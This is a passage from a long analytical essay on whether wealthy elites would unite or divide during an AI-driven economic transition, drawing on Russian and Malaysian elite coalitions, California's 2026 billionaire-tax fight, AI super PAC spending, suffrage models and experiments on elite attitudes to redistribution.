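| American corporate leaders | Competition, different industries, attitudes to unions | Regulation, inflation, foreign competition, distrust of business | Six to ten years | Until about the mid-1980s |
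| Russian bankers | Rivalry over state assets | The likely election of a Communist president | A few months | About a year after the election |

Russia best fits the pattern of wealthy groups uniting against a shared threat and splitting after it passes. The bankers united when Zyuganov threatened all of them, and were enemies again within about a year of his defeat. The American case also fits if Mizruchi is right that victory divided business leaders.

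Malaysia fits only the first half. The 1969 riots ended within weeks and the communist insurgency formally ended in 1989, but the coalition survived for almost three more decades. Perhaps its members still feared more riots. They had also built a party, a bureaucracy and a police force that kept working after the original fear faded, and leaving the coalition meant losing access to all three. The Russian bankers, by contrast, had cooperated on an election campaign, which ended in July 1996.

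South Vietnam is a problem for the first half. Its elites faced an unusually dangerous enemy, since the communists were fighting them both inside the country and from the North. Yet Slater rates its state, party and army as weak, and the country collapsed in 1975. He lists it as an exception to the theory that external threats build strong states. His own theory is about internal unrest, but South Vietnam had a great deal of that too.

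Russia after 2000 is another exception, because the oligarchs didn't unite against Putin even though he threatened all of them. Most Russians would have supported him against them, and in a 2003 poll 77 percent wanted a full or partial review of privatisation. The oligarchs probably didn't unite because Putin let each of them stay safe by keeping quiet. Zyuganov couldn't make that offer convincingly, because his party opposed private ownership of big industry in general. A threat seems to unite rich people when none of them can escape it alone. A wealth tax with many exemptions might therefore meet less united opposition than one with none, although it would raise less money.

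The 2017 tax campaign and the Russian business association's lobbying for lower taxes show that people can also unite to gain something, without any new danger.

A more basic problem with the evidence is that this section includes the American and Russian cases because they are famous examples of the rich uniting. They can show that quick or large-scale cooperation is possible, but not how often it happens. Anyone who looks at what came before such cases will nearly always find something that frightened the rich. Suppose unrest alarms the rich in 50 countries and they unite in ten. A historian who studies only those ten will find a threat every time and may conclude that threats unite the rich, even though the rich failed to unite in the other 40.

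Slater does better on this point because his seven countries include failures as well as successes. He argues that choosing one region does little harm because Southeast Asia varies so much. But seven countries is a small sample. It is also hard to measure whether elites saw a threat as unmanageable separately from whether they united, since the best sign that they saw it that way is that they joined a pact. A stricter test would record what elites feared before anyone knew what they would do.

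Research on Russian oligarchs has a related weakness. In *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*, Braguinsky criticizes earlier studies for relying on anecdotes or on a handful of tycoons, six in one well-known book. The most famous oligarchs were famous partly because they went into politics, and hundreds of less prominent rich Russians may have stayed out of the 1996 campaign.

The times in the table are more reliable than the pattern, because one clear case is enough to show that a wealthy group can unite quickly. Russia's bankers united within months, much less time than even a fast transition would take. They were few, knew one another, already owned the television networks, and had a sitting president to support. American executives took most of a decade because they had to set up organisations, hire lobbyists and win over the public. Their successors wouldn't have to start again, because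 the Business Roundtable and the lobbying offices are still in Washington.

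## What did the rich do in 2026 when their wealth and their AI companies were at stake?

Two contests in November 2026 involved people who own or invest in AI companies. In California, voters decided whether to tax billionaires' fortunes. In congressional races, AI companies and their investors backed candidates with different views on how to regulate AI. Nearly all the rich donors in the tax contest were on the same side, but in the congressional races they spent much of their money against each other.

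### A tax on about 250 people

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of every billionaire who lived in California on 1 January 2026. *California's Billionaires Spent $333 Million to Kill a One-Time 5 Percent Tax* (Armitage, 2026), a newsletter article that strongly favours the tax, cites a *Forbes* count of roughly 250 such people. Together they own an estimated $2.3 trillion, an average of about $9 billion each.

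This wealth grew 144 percent between 2023 and 2025, fuelled by the AI boom, according to Boll, Saez and Zucman's *California Billionaires*. Its owners pay about 0.2 percent of it a year in state income tax, so Proposition 40 would have cost them as much as 25 years of that tax.

A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, sponsored the measure to make up for federal cuts to health care. The union expected it to raise $100 billion. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) reports that the state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office made a more cautious estimate of tens of billions over several years. The office also thought the state might lose up to $1 billion a year in income tax from billionaires.

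The residence date made the tax hard to escape. Some billionaires, including Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, started cutting ties with California in advance. But anyone still living there on New Year's Day would owe the tax even if they moved to Texas the next day. Like the Russian bankers who feared a Communist president in 1996, those who stayed could no longer escape individually.

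They organised quickly. Bloomberg Government's *California Billionaires Unite to Beat Wealth Tax, Gain Influence* (2026) reported that Brin and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, were funding a new political group called Building a Better California by 29 January, nine months before the vote.

### Who paid for the campaign

Building a Better California raised about $333 million from about 80 donors, according to Armitage. Brin gave $102 million, Schmidt $40.2 million, the venture capitalist John Doerr $40 million, and Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, $33.1 million. Those four gave 65 percent of the money. Vinod Khosla, an investor, and Chris Larsen, a founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, gave $12.5 million each. The other donors gave an average of a little over $1 million.

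Brin had enough at stake to pay for everything himself. *Billionaire Sergey Brin is building political infrastructure that will last* (Hong, 2026) cites an estimate of $231 billion for his fortune, on which the tax would be nearly $12 billion. *Google co-founder Sergey Brin has now spent $100 million* (Rogelberg) puts the possible bill at $13 billion. On either figure, spending $333 million was worthwhile if it made the tax 3 percentage points less likely to pass. This assumes Brin would have owed the tax, which depends on whether he had really left the state in time.

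Self-interest explains the smaller donors less well. Suppose the $333 million cut the chance of the tax passing by 20 percentage points and each dollar contributed equally. A donor could then expect to save more than he gave only if he had over $33 billion, and few Californians do. Some donors may have expected to face the same tax again. Frank Slootman, chairman of the software company Snowflake, gave $5 million and predicted that the tax's supporters would "be at it again in two years". Others opposed the tax on principle. Brin, who was born in the Soviet Union, said that he had "fled socialism" with his family and didn't want California to end up in the same place.

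Even so, most of the people who would have owed the tax seem to have let others pay for the fight against it. Hong cites a *Politico* analysis that found at least 30 current and former Californian billionaires among the donors. If all 80 of the group's donors were billionaires, as Armitage says, about two-thirds of the 250 gave it nothing. If only 30 were, the share is nearly nine-tenths. The free riding that Olson predicted was widespread, but it didn't matter much because a few people gave so much.

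### How large was the spending gap?

Published totals for the campaign range from $170 million to nearly $390 million. Some include what a group raised, others what it passed on to other committees, and others what it spent. Only some include money for Propositions 41 and 42, two other measures on the same ballot that Building a Better California promoted as a way to stop the tax.

California's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, has the best record of who gave what. Its lists of top donors (FPPC, 2026) run to 18 November. The $378 million total comes from *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026).

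| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $333 million | What Building a Better California had raised, according to reports around election day |
| $304 million | What the same group had spent on the three measures by 20 October, according to Hong |
| $378 million | What billionaires spent to defeat Proposition 40, according to Hwang |
| $170 million | What top donors gave to committees formed to oppose Proposition 40 |
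| $388 million | What top donors gave to those committees and to the ones formed to support Propositions 41 and 42 |
| $32 million | What top donors gave to the union's committee, which supported Proposition 40 and opposed the other two |

Hwang reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. That ratio holds only if the money for Propositions 41 and 42 counts as money against the tax. On Proposition 40 alone, the FPPC lists show a ratio of about five to one. The larger ratio is still reasonable, because the union had to campaign on all three measures with its $32 million.

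The FPPC lists also show that Building a Better California gave about $377 million to the three campaigns, more than the $333 million it had supposedly raised. The lower figure was probably out of date by election day. The group supplied about 97 percent of the money on its side. Most of the rest came from a separate committee, Golden State Promise, to which Larsen and Ripple gave $5 million each.

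Official totals can also understate how much the rich have given. On 2 August, the California Secretary of State (2026) listed $31.4 million in favour of Proposition 40 and $11.3 million against it. Brin alone had given about $100 million by the middle of that month, but Building a Better California had not yet passed most of its money to the committees the state was counting.

### Who dissented

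Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager who was running for governor, endorsed the tax and called himself "the billionaire who wants to tax other billionaires". Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Meta, said he would stay in California and arranged with his company to pay the tax without losing his ownership stake. Deseret News (2026) quotes a member of Patriotic Millionaires, a group of rich people who want to pay more tax, but someone with only millions would have owed nothing under Proposition 40.

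Hardly any rich supporters of the tax gave much money to the campaign for it. The union and its committees supplied 98 percent of the money on the FPPC's list of top donors in favour. The largest gift from an individual was $201,000, and Brin gave about 500 times as much to the other side.

Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* describes other ways some AI leaders have proposed to share the gains from AI. Elon Musk wants the federal government to send everyone a "universal high income". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, favours giving people a share of AI computing power. Neither idea would necessarily reduce existing fortunes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further, arguing that billionaires should support higher taxes on AI wealth because otherwise they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

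### Why did the tax lose?

By 9 November, 5.79 million people had voted against Proposition 40 and 5.16 million for it, or 52.9 to 47.1 percent. If 3 in every 100 voters had switched from no to yes, the tax would have passed. A campaign that outspends its opponents tenfold could plausibly persuade that many people, but voters also had other reasons to vote no.

The Democratic Party was split over the tax. Governor Gavin Newsom tried to negotiate it off the ballot and later endorsed Proposition 42. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna campaigned for the tax. Fortune (2026) reports that the California Democratic Party endorsed it in August, although the party's candidate for governor, Xavier Becerra, opposed it. In *The Billionaires' Boy*, an opinion article, Meyerson (2026) accuses Newsom of threatening potential allies of the campaign. If that is right, Newsom helped the donors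 in a way that advertising couldn't have.

Groups that usually side with Democrats also opposed the tax. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association worried about how the state would divide the money and about the effect on its budget if rich taxpayers left. California relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents. Like the governments Block described, it had reason to fear that investors would leave even if no one organised them.

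Voters were divided over the tax. In an Associated Press poll, most voters under 30 supported it, but about seven in ten of those aged 65 or over opposed it. Only about half of voters with household incomes below $100,000 were in favour, though hardly any of them could ever have owed it.

A different tax on the same ballot, Proposition 3, passed by 60 to 40 percent. It made permanent an existing surcharge on incomes above about $371,000. The state's largest teachers' union gave $60 million to the campaign, and even Building a Better California endorsed the measure. No opposing committee raised the $1 million needed to appear on the FPPC's lists.

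A billionaire has good reason to prefer Proposition 3, which doesn't tax unsold shares. Its surcharge falls on roughly the top 2 percent of earners, a far larger group than billionaires, and each person in it has much less to lose, so Olson would expect little organised resistance. The endorsement may also have helped win over the teachers' union, which opposed Proposition 40. The comparison suggests that voters are willing to tax the rich when the very richest don't object. But extending a familiar tax is easier than passing the first tax of its kind in the country.

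Propositions 41 and 42 gave the donors two more ways to defeat the billionaire tax, Proposition 40. Proposition 41 would have made it harder for the state to spend the proceeds of new taxes. Proposition 42 would amend the state constitution to ban new state taxes on personal property, including shares and other financial assets. If either got more yes votes than Proposition 40, it could have stopped the tax even if a majority had approved the tax. Fortune cites a survey in which 72 percent of voters had heard of the billionaire tax but fewer than a third knew of the other two measures.

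By 8 November Proposition 41 was failing. Proposition 42 was ahead 51.6 to 48.4 percent on the evening of 9 November, with mail ballots still arriving. Proposition 42 comes closest to entrenchment of anything in this story, because it would rule out a state wealth tax before AI has displaced many workers. Californians can amend their constitution again by a simple majority, so the ban wouldn't be permanent. The union plans to return to the ballot in 2028, but would first have to remove or get around the ban if Proposition 42 passes.

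### Rival AI money in the congressional races

AI donors acted mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists gifts of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

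A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later to counter it and supports binding safety rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the network, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million of his own. Two smaller groups that favour regulation, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, drew support from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

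AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The groups spent far less on elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports $79 million across 68 seats. Gage, using a different tracker, reports $72.3 million, of which Leading the Future and its allies spent $27.9 million and groups favouring regulation spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, so about $50 million went to something other than the election spending Gage counted, unless part of the original sum was pledges that donors never paid.

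The two networks spent most heavily on a Democratic primary in New York City. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates AI companies. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future a supporter.

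After the primaries, the AI groups became much more cautious. Sledge finds that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive races and lost all three, including the Senate race in South Carolina, where the Democrat called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Most of Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. The two smaller groups opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost.

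These results show little about what the money achieved. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group that backed Democrats or attacked Republicans would have done well even if its advertisements had persuaded nobody. Voters were unhappy about AI, and voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

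Technology money did better in races that attracted less attention. In *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races*, Wolffe (2026) counts at least nine Democrats backed by technology companies who won seats in California's legislature. The legislature will consider rules on AI and data centres, so those seats may matter more to the industry than a few lost seats in Congress.

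### Could AI companies agree to slow down?

Leaders of rival AI companies also spoke publicly in favour of slowing AI development. An agreement to slow down, like a cartel, would be much harder to keep than an agreement to fund a campaign, because a company that didn't slow down could take customers from those that did.

The law makes an agreement harder still. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby the government together, even for laws that would make them richer. But competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from fixing prices or restricting supply. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one.

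On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, September 2026). Public statements favouring a slowdown are weak evidence of a deal to carry one out, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown.

Voluntary safety commitments carry less legal risk if each company makes its own than if companies agree on them together. Separate commitments are also easier to abandon, because a company has no obligation to its rivals to keep them.

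American law therefore makes it easy for the rich to cooperate against a tax but hard for them to cooperate on slowing AI, even though a slowdown could give displaced workers more time to organise. An antitrust waiver would let companies agree on how fast to develop AI, but they might also agree on terms that keep new competitors out.

### Why they united over wealth and divided over AI

A wealth tax takes the same share of every billionaire's fortune, so they can all agree that they would be better off without one. But AI rules affect each company differently. A strict safety law might be a small burden for a company that already does most of what it requires, and a large one for an investor with money in 50 start-ups. Russia's oligarchs split in the same way over joining the World Trade Organization. Some AI donors also think advanced AI could be catastrophic, while others think regulation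 is the greater danger.

Larsen gave at least $17.5 million to the campaign against the wealth tax, where Brin and Schmidt were his allies. But in the congressional races, he opposed Andreessen and the Brockmans by funding a group allied with Public First. OpenAI and Anthropic can also agree when neither has much to lose. For example, each gave $500,000 to the same campaign for a California housing bond.

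But Larsen is an exception among the largest donors. Brin, Doerr and Collison don't appear among the main funders of the AI super PACs, and Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans don't appear among the main funders of the tax campaign. The comparison is therefore mostly between different people from the same industry. The kinds of vote also differ. A ballot measure is about one question, while a candidate for Congress has positions on abortion, immigration and many other issues, which makes it harder for donors to unite, whatever they think about AI.

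The two contests still suggest which divisions among the rich could help the displaced. When AI companies disagreed about regulation, people who wanted stricter rules gained allies with tens of millions of dollars to spend, while people who wanted to tax billionaires had a union, a few politicians and almost no rich donors. The division over AI rules may not extend to taxes, since the two networks were arguing about safety and which government should make the rules, not about who should receive the income from AI.

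All of this happened in one country in one year, when unemployment was about 4 percent. China's government would not have let its billionaires run such a campaign against it. Voters who had lost their livelihoods to AI might have supported the tax in much larger numbers.

The donors' aims were also much more modest than control of the state. They tried to win a vote, and did so legally, with advertisements and rival ballot measures. Because the tax failed, we don't know how far they would have gone to resist it if it had passed.

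## Would some of the rich side with the displaced?

Divisions among the rich help the displaced most when some of the rich change sides. A counter-elite is a group of wealthy, educated or well-connected people who lead or fund opposition to the people in power. California's wealth tax barely had one behind it in 2026, because its few rich supporters gave it almost no money. Donors who favoured AI regulation spent heavily, but on safety rules. An AI transition could still push more people into opposition, because it threatens some careers near the top as well as those at the bottom.

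### Lawyers with nothing to lose

Peter Turchin, who uses historical data to study why societies become unstable, argues that poor and angry people rarely overthrow a government alone. They need organisers, who usually come from breakaway parts of the elite. His extreme example of a group with no power is American horses, whose number fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960, partly because of engines, and society hardly noticed. Men without degrees have some power, but in Turchin's view they lack leaders, so they can do little except vote for populists such as Donald Trump.

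People with advanced degrees could lead the displaced, because AI threatens them too and they have the skills and contacts to organise. Turchin worries most about lawyers. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained as lawyers, and the US had 4 lawyers per 1,000 people in 2010, up from 1.5 in 1970. Among new law graduates in 2020, about a quarter of reported salaries were around $190,000 and about half were around $60,000, with almost none in between. Many of the lower-paid graduates owed $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work. He says societies with so many frustrated graduates have usually ended up with a revolution, a civil war or both.

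This evidence is weaker than it looks. Many famous revolutionaries were lawyers, but lawyers also run many stable governments. A fair test would also count the countries that had too many graduates and stayed calm. In the United States, for example, the number of lawyers per head more than doubled in 40 years without a revolution.

Turchin takes the link between surplus graduates and revolutions from a book by the sociologist Jack Goldstone. Goldstone later wrote that he had understated the role of ideology, as a reader of Turchin's blog pointed out. To revolt, people also need a story in which their rulers are evil and change is possible. The same reader thought the US had too few angry young people for a revolution, and another objected that the salary chart was old. Turchin replied that the salary distribution still has two peaks, though the upper one is shrinking. He agreed that the number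 of young people is falling, but thinks other causes matter more.

Even if Turchin is right, most of these people would bring skills but little money. An unemployed lawyer, for example, is already one of the displaced. She might also want something narrow, such as a law reserving court work for humans, which wouldn't help a lorry driver. And a protest movement could get cheap legal advice from the AI system that replaced her, so it would need her less.

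### Why would an elite widen the vote?

People who are still comfortably in the elite can also gain by giving power to outsiders. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) tries to explain why Britain's elite let more people vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884.

With round numbers, their simplest example is a country of 100 people who have $1 each, where only 50 of them, the elite, can vote. The government can spend the whole $100 on clean water, which is worth $3 to every person, or give the money to chosen voters. If one party promises water, its rival can win by offering $3.01 each to 33 of the 50 voters. The other 17 members of the elite and the 50 people who can't vote then get nothing.

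If everyone can vote, 33 votes out of 100 are no longer enough to win, so both parties promise water. The 17 members of the elite who would have got nothing now get $3 worth of water, and the other 33 lose only a cent. A member who doesn't know which group he will be in next time should want everyone to have the vote.

In the full model, a majority of the elite, though no longer all of them, favours widening the vote if public goods are valuable enough. Lizzeri and Persico also prove that if politics is only about dividing up money, every member of the elite opposes widening the vote, because each new voter takes a share.

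The British record fits the model fairly well. In 1822 Lord John Russell told Parliament that members for boroughs with fewer than 500 people had voted 19 to 1 for projects he considered wasteful, while members for boroughs with more than 5,000 had voted 66 to 47 against them. Between 1790 and 1890, local government's share of public spending rose from 17 to 41 percent, and much of the increase went on sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and epidemics that began in London's poor East End spread to the richer west. Meanwhile, spending on poor relief fell from 2 percent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century.

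Lizzeri and Persico don't rule out that fear of revolution played a part. *Conquered or Granted?*, a statistical history of suffrage around the world, strongly supports the view that elites gave votes to poorer classes because they felt threatened.

Displaced people in today's democracies already have the vote, so the model applies here to removing the vote rather than extending it. If the rich took the vote away from them, politicians could buy a majority of the remaining voters with contracts and favours, and everyone outside that majority would lose. A property developer with no friends in government would therefore have a selfish reason to defend universal suffrage.

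That reason to side with the displaced lasts only while the rich need something from government that benefits everyone. Victorian factory owners needed healthy cities and, later, educated workers, but AI owners would have much less use for the latter. The model implies that if the only question left were who gets the proceeds of AI, all the rich would gain from a smaller electorate. But they might still need government to protect them against engineered diseases or dangerous AI systems, as factory owners needed it to build sewers, since even billionaires would struggle to buy that protection privately.

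Some divisions could also make an elite less willing to share. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) models how secure property rights spread beyond a small group and finds that identity divisions make this harder. The ethnic and religious differences in premise 2 could therefore hurt the displaced as well as help them.

### Owners who fear the state more than the poor

Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that newly rich people often have more to fear from an autocrat, who can take their property without asking anyone, than from poor people voting to tax them. Many theories of democracy instead assume that the rich resist it because they fear those taxes.

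In their model, a landed elite controls the state and takes part of everyone else's income. A growing group of industrialists and professionals, the bourgeoisie, has money but no say in government. The masses are "politically inert" in the basic version. The bourgeoisie rebels if

*p* × (*D* − *A*) > *c*

Here *p* is its chance of winning, *D* is what it would have in a partial democracy it ran, *A* is what it has under the autocracy, and *c* is the cost of fighting.

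Suppose the bourgeoisie earns $100 billion a year and the autocrat takes 40 percent, leaving $60 billion. In its own democracy it would pay 20 percent and get public services worth $5 billion to it, leaving it with the equivalent of $85 billion, a gain of $25 billion. If a rebellion costs $10 billion, it is worth trying if the chance of success is above 40 percent. If the bourgeoisie's income doubles, the gain rises to $45 billion and the threshold falls to 22 percent. Its chance of winning also rises, because it can spend more on the rebellion.

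Ansell and Samuels tested this on data from 1850 to 1993. Autocracies with income inequality near the top of the range were four to six times as likely to democratize in a given year as those near the bottom. Unequal land ownership had the opposite effect. Ansell and Samuels (2015) report in *Assessing the Relationship between Inequality and Democratization* that they found the same pattern in their later book.

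The result isn't fully secure, because it lost statistical significance in the strictest test. That test compared each country only with itself and allowed for worldwide trends, but it also had a third fewer cases. Income inequality also mattered only for moves out of full autocracy, and most of those led to partial democracy. Partial democracy is roughly what a bourgeoisie would want, since it protects their property without giving the poor control of tax policy.

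In an interview for the University of Oxford's *A Review of Inequality and Democratization*, Ansell says almost all the action in regime change takes place among relatively wealthy people. He thinks the poor rarely do well in the short run under any political system, but they still benefit from limits on the state because autocrats rob them too.

AI owners could push for limits on government, as the bourgeoisie did, wherever a party or president controlled the state without them. Jack Ma and Mikhail Khodorkovsky would have been safer with courts that could overrule the government. Such courts would also protect displaced people from arbitrary arrest, but wouldn't give them an income.

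Rich people can also leave instead of fighting. Ansell mentions members of the Chinese and Gulf elites who buy homes in London in case they need to flee, which makes autocracy less frightening for them. Data centres are much harder to move than money, so AI owners may have more reason than most rich people to stay and resist.

### Do rich people want to share?

Some of the rich might help the displaced simply because they think it is fair. Researchers have tested this by giving people real money to divide.

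The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015) describes one such experiment, which Raymond Fisman and three colleagues ran with 208 Yale Law School students. Each student divided money with an anonymous person, and the researchers varied how much the student had to give up for each dollar the other person received. When giving became more expensive, some students, whom the researchers called efficiency-focused, spent a smaller share on the other person, which keeps the combined total high. Others spent a larger share to keep the two payments closer together.

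Almost 80 percent of the Yale students were efficiency-focused, compared with just under half of 309 Americans aged 40 or under. The students were also more selfish than the general sample, even though self-described Democrats outnumbered Republicans among them by more than ten to one.

The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, objects that someone can play to win in a game and still want the government to redistribute wealth, much as George Soros does in real life. That is a fair point about individuals, but The Practice reports that the measure helped predict support for candidates who favoured redistribution.

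Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2019), in *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?*, removed selfishness as a factor by asking people to divide other people's money. They recruited 465 Americans from the top 5 percent, with household incomes above $250,000 or at least $1 million in financial assets, and 417 from the rest of the population. Each participant saw two workers who had done the same five-minute task, one of whom had received $6 and the other nothing. The participant could move any whole number of dollars between them.

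When the better worker had won the $6, the top 5 percent moved 23.8 percent of it and everyone else moved 26.3 percent, a gap that chance could explain. Another version added some luck by giving each worker a 20 percent chance of having their work ignored. The top 5 percent then moved 27.4 percent and everyone else moved 32.9 percent. The gap was largest when luck alone had decided who got the money.

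These differences are real but small. In the version that mixed work and luck, the poorer worker got about $1.64 from the rich and $1.97 from everyone else. The top 5 percent also gave a larger share of their income to charity, so they may object less to giving than to letting the government decide who receives their money.

The published version, *Wealthy Americans and redistribution* (Cohn, Jessen and colleagues, 2023), adds that people who had made their own fortunes accepted the most inequality, while those born rich resembled the general public. Most AI fortunes are new. If the pattern holds for billionaires, AI founders would accept more inequality than their children, who probably wouldn't inherit in time to make a difference if the transition lasts only a few years.

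Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, ran a similar experiment with 271 business students at Cornell University. When a coin flip had decided who got the $6, the students gave the loser about $1.70, while ordinary Americans in an earlier study gave about $1.90. On a scale from 0, an equal split, to 1, where one worker keeps everything, the students left inequality at 0.43, compared with about 0.36 for ordinary Americans.

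The students cared much more than the public does about money lost in redistribution. When the loser received only 50 cents for every dollar taken from the winner, the students chose a level of inequality 0.20 higher, while ordinary Americans in earlier studies barely reacted to such a loss. Preuss and colleagues note that differences in experimental methods might explain the gap that Fisman found, but their own design closely follows the one used with the public.

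The students' dislike of waste could help the displaced. A common argument against redistribution is that people work less when the government taxes their wages or pays them without requiring work. If AI does the work, that problem mostly disappears, so elites who care about efficiency have one less reason to object. They could still worry that taxes on capital would discourage investment, though a stable tax on uninvested profits would avoid much of that.

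### What if generosity cost almost nothing?

AI could make the rich so wealthy that a tiny fraction of their money would end poverty. According to the essay that *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to, American billionaires could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth by giving away 1 percent of their wealth if that wealth first doubled 16 times, to roughly 70,000 times its current level.

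The arithmetic is right. Giving $500,000 to each of 8 billion people costs $4,000 trillion. If that is 1 percent of billionaires' wealth, they must have $400,000 trillion. Dividing by the growth factor of 70,000 gives a starting point of $5.7 trillion, a reasonable figure for American billionaires in 2024. Sixteen doublings multiply a fortune by 65,536, which is close to that factor. The starting figure hardly matters, because billionaires who began twice as rich would need only one fewer doubling.

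How long this takes depends almost entirely on growth:

| Growth in billionaires' wealth | Time to grow 70,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 377 years |
| 144 percent every two years, as in California from 2023 to 2025 | 25 years |
| Doubling every six months | 8 years |
| Doubling every three months | 4 years |

So generosity on this scale becomes cheap within a decade only if growth is far faster than any in history. In 2024, American billionaires could have given away everything they owned and provided about $700 to each person in the world. Paying $500,000 to each of the about 340 million people in the US alone would be easier, but billionaires' wealth would still have to grow 3,000-fold before 1 percent of it could cover the payments.

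The money also has to buy what people need. AI could make food and medicine very cheap, but it can't make more land on Earth. If billionaires bid up the price of land, a house could cost more than the whole gift.

The rich may not give even when giving would cost them little. Proposition 40 would have left California's billionaires nearly all their recent gains, and some of them still spent money to defeat it. They may have objected more to being forced than to the cost. But most billionaires could already give away half their money without changing how they live, so another 16 doublings of their wealth might not make them more willing to give.

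One reason for hope is that the rich don't all have to agree to give. One very generous owner could support the displaced, even if the average owner gave nothing. Sergey Brin's $231 billion is about 4 percent of $5.7 trillion. If his share stayed the same through all 16 doublings, he could support everyone on Earth with a quarter of his fortune.

They would also need him to remain generous. If he gave each person the $500,000 in shares that returned 5 percent a year, each would have $25,000 a year to live on, and he would have to take the shares back if he changed his mind. If he only promised everyone $25,000 a year, he could stop paying. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and can't credibly promise not to.

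OpenAI has already revised a promise of this kind. Its investors could once earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to a nonprofit. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that the plan was plausibly to share the proceeds of superhuman AI as a basic income, though the company never made this clear. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would restructure, and one investor spoke of removing the cap. The restructuring finished in October 2025. Investors now hold ordinary shares, and the nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company. That stake could still be worth a great deal, but the nonprofit would no longer get nearly all the profit if AI raised returns far beyond the old cap.

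### What could the displaced offer in return?

A rich person acting out of self-interest would side with the displaced only if they could help him win. When Ansell and Samuels extend their model to include an alliance between the bourgeoisie and the masses, the alliance is more likely to win than the bourgeoisie alone, but the masses then set taxes higher than the bourgeoisie would like.

In the earlier example, suppose the bourgeoisie has a 50 percent chance of winning alone. Winning alone would be worth $25 billion, so its expected gain is $12.5 billion before the cost of fighting. If the masses would raise its taxes from 20 to 30 percent, winning with them is worth only $15 billion. The alliance is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning above 83 percent. People who can't strike, and who face machines instead of soldiers, might add little to that chance.

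In a working election the displaced would add much more, because they could be most of the voters. Parties in Lizzeri and Persico's model give money only to people who can vote, so having the vote would be enough to make the displaced worth courting. An AI owner who wanted the government to break up a rival could fund a candidate who promised everyone a larger basic income, paid for by taxes on the rival.

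Maréchal, Cohn and Yusof (2024) find that the preferences of people in the lower socioeconomic group best predict how much redistribution happens. Both experts and ordinary citizens had expected otherwise. This is encouraging for people whose main source of influence is their vote. But poorer voters have so far also been workers, so we can't infer from this finding how much influence they would have without jobs.

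*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a far future in which plutocrats might each rule a space colony and compete for subjects by offering better living conditions. This would help the displaced only if plutocrats wanted human company and people were free to leave.

Other owners could also buy a defector back. If siding with the displaced would bring him $15 billion, they could offer him a licence worth $16 billion. The displaced could not match that offer, but they could vote against his candidate at the next election, so he would have to consider their anger as long as he expected that election to take place.

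## Would a fast transition leave the rich too little time to agree?

Premise 4 of the reply is that a fast transition leaves the rich too little time to act together. Speed could make this hard for three reasons. People who have never worked together need time to learn whom they can rely on. Owners who don't yet know which of them will end up rich can't tell what a deal is worth to them. And someone who is about to become much more powerful can't credibly promise to share later. More time to talk would help with the first two problems, but not with the third if power is shifting quickly.

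### Learning to rely on one another

The economist Roberto Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, asked how a group can become large without its members losing confidence in one another. Students played a game in which a group does only as well as its least committed member. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. If a player picks *x* and the lowest number anyone picks is *m*, the player earns, in dollars,

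0.20 + 0.20*m* − 0.10*x*

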